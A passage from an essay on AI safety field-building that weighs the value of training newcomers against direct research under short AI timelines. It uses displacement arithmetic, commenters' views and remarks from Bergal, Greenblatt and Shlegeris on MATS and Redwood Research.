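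Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion. If they are right, someone who starts a year of research training now will finish around when AI systems overtake the best human researchers.

Training still has value, because the forecast is uncertain and assumes that nobody slows AI development. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people's research stops being useful in one year and a 50% chance that it stays useful for ten. Someone who needs a year of training can expect 4.5 years of useful work, compared with 5.5 for someone already trained. Almost all the value of the training comes from the second case, which includes worlds where governments or companies agree to a pause. A funder who planned only for the most likely date would miss this. However, a year of work just before AI overtakes researchers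 may be worth far more than a year in a calm decade, which is the reasoning behind a high QARY discount rate.

### Whether newcomers can still catch up

One commenter guessed that half of next year's newcomers will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Someone replied that newcomers don't need five years of experience to be useful, especially as capable people are already using the models to learn faster. Bergal replied that people often start doing useful work within a year, and she thinks short timelines count mainly against programmes for school pupils. Another reader had seen even school pupils start doing useful work within a year.

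The commenter who thought research accounts for little of the field's impact said most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they might do about it. The first commenter conceded the point for policy and communications, but added that people who can't contribute to research will find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators. The first commenter also said that an AI agent may soon be able to do the job of managing other agents in place of anyone who lacks some minimum knowledge of AI safety.

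A newcomer is useful if they add something that another copy of the best model wouldn't, so requiring them to catch up with that model is too demanding a test. In the displacement formula, the replacement for a junior researcher may now be an AI agent, and as agents improve, w approaches 1 and the value of the placement approaches zero. Employers in Teichman's interviews expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice bad code that juniors often accept. Judgement about which research is worth doing and skill with people should stay valuable for longer.

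That weakens the case for bootcamps that mainly teach people to carry out other people's experiments. It affects policy fellowships less, though a government job may require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. Żurek also notes that hands-on experience of institutions is hard to replace with reading. A year may be too short to gain that experience from scratch. With so little time, it makes more sense to teach experienced officials about AI than to teach students about both AI and institutions.

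### Capacity-building compared with direct work

Displacement supports Bergal's claim that many new hires at safety organisations would do more good building capacity. If one of them leaves a research job and the runner-up who takes it is 90% as good, the field loses only a tenth of that person's research output.

Suppose the person who leaves spends one year setting up a programme and a second training its first participants, who start work in the third. If useful work ends after three years, the move has cost the field 0.3 years of research, so the programme breaks even if it adds a third of an equally good person. If nobody could replace the founder, it has to add three. With a ten-year horizon, two would be more than enough. If there are only two years left, it can't break even at all. (This ignores the other staff, the money and any later cohorts.)

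Only the people left after displacement count as added, so much depends on what the new organisation does. Another fellowship for junior researchers would join a crowded part of the market. Several of the projects Bergal would like to see are different, such as programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists. The claim is also weaker for senior researchers than for most new hires, because senior researchers are the supervisors everyone else is short of.

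Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees that people undervalue capacity-building, but puts more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their own work. This has a clear advantage on short timelines, because a researcher can start mentoring someone next month without first spending a year setting up an organisation.

Buck Shlegeris sees MATS and Redwood as representing two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He is unsure which has worked better, but he thinks MATS looks "at the very least competitive" and is glad of the huge amount of research it has helped produce. He says a rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on MATS in its early days has turned out badly.

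That is a notable concession from the head of a research organisation, though it is a judgement about the past, when new researchers had more time and faced less competition from AI. The two approaches also depend on each other. MATS needed Redwood's researchers to train Adam Kaufman, and Redwood found an employee through MATS. Moving too many experienced people out of research would leave programmes like MATS without mentors.
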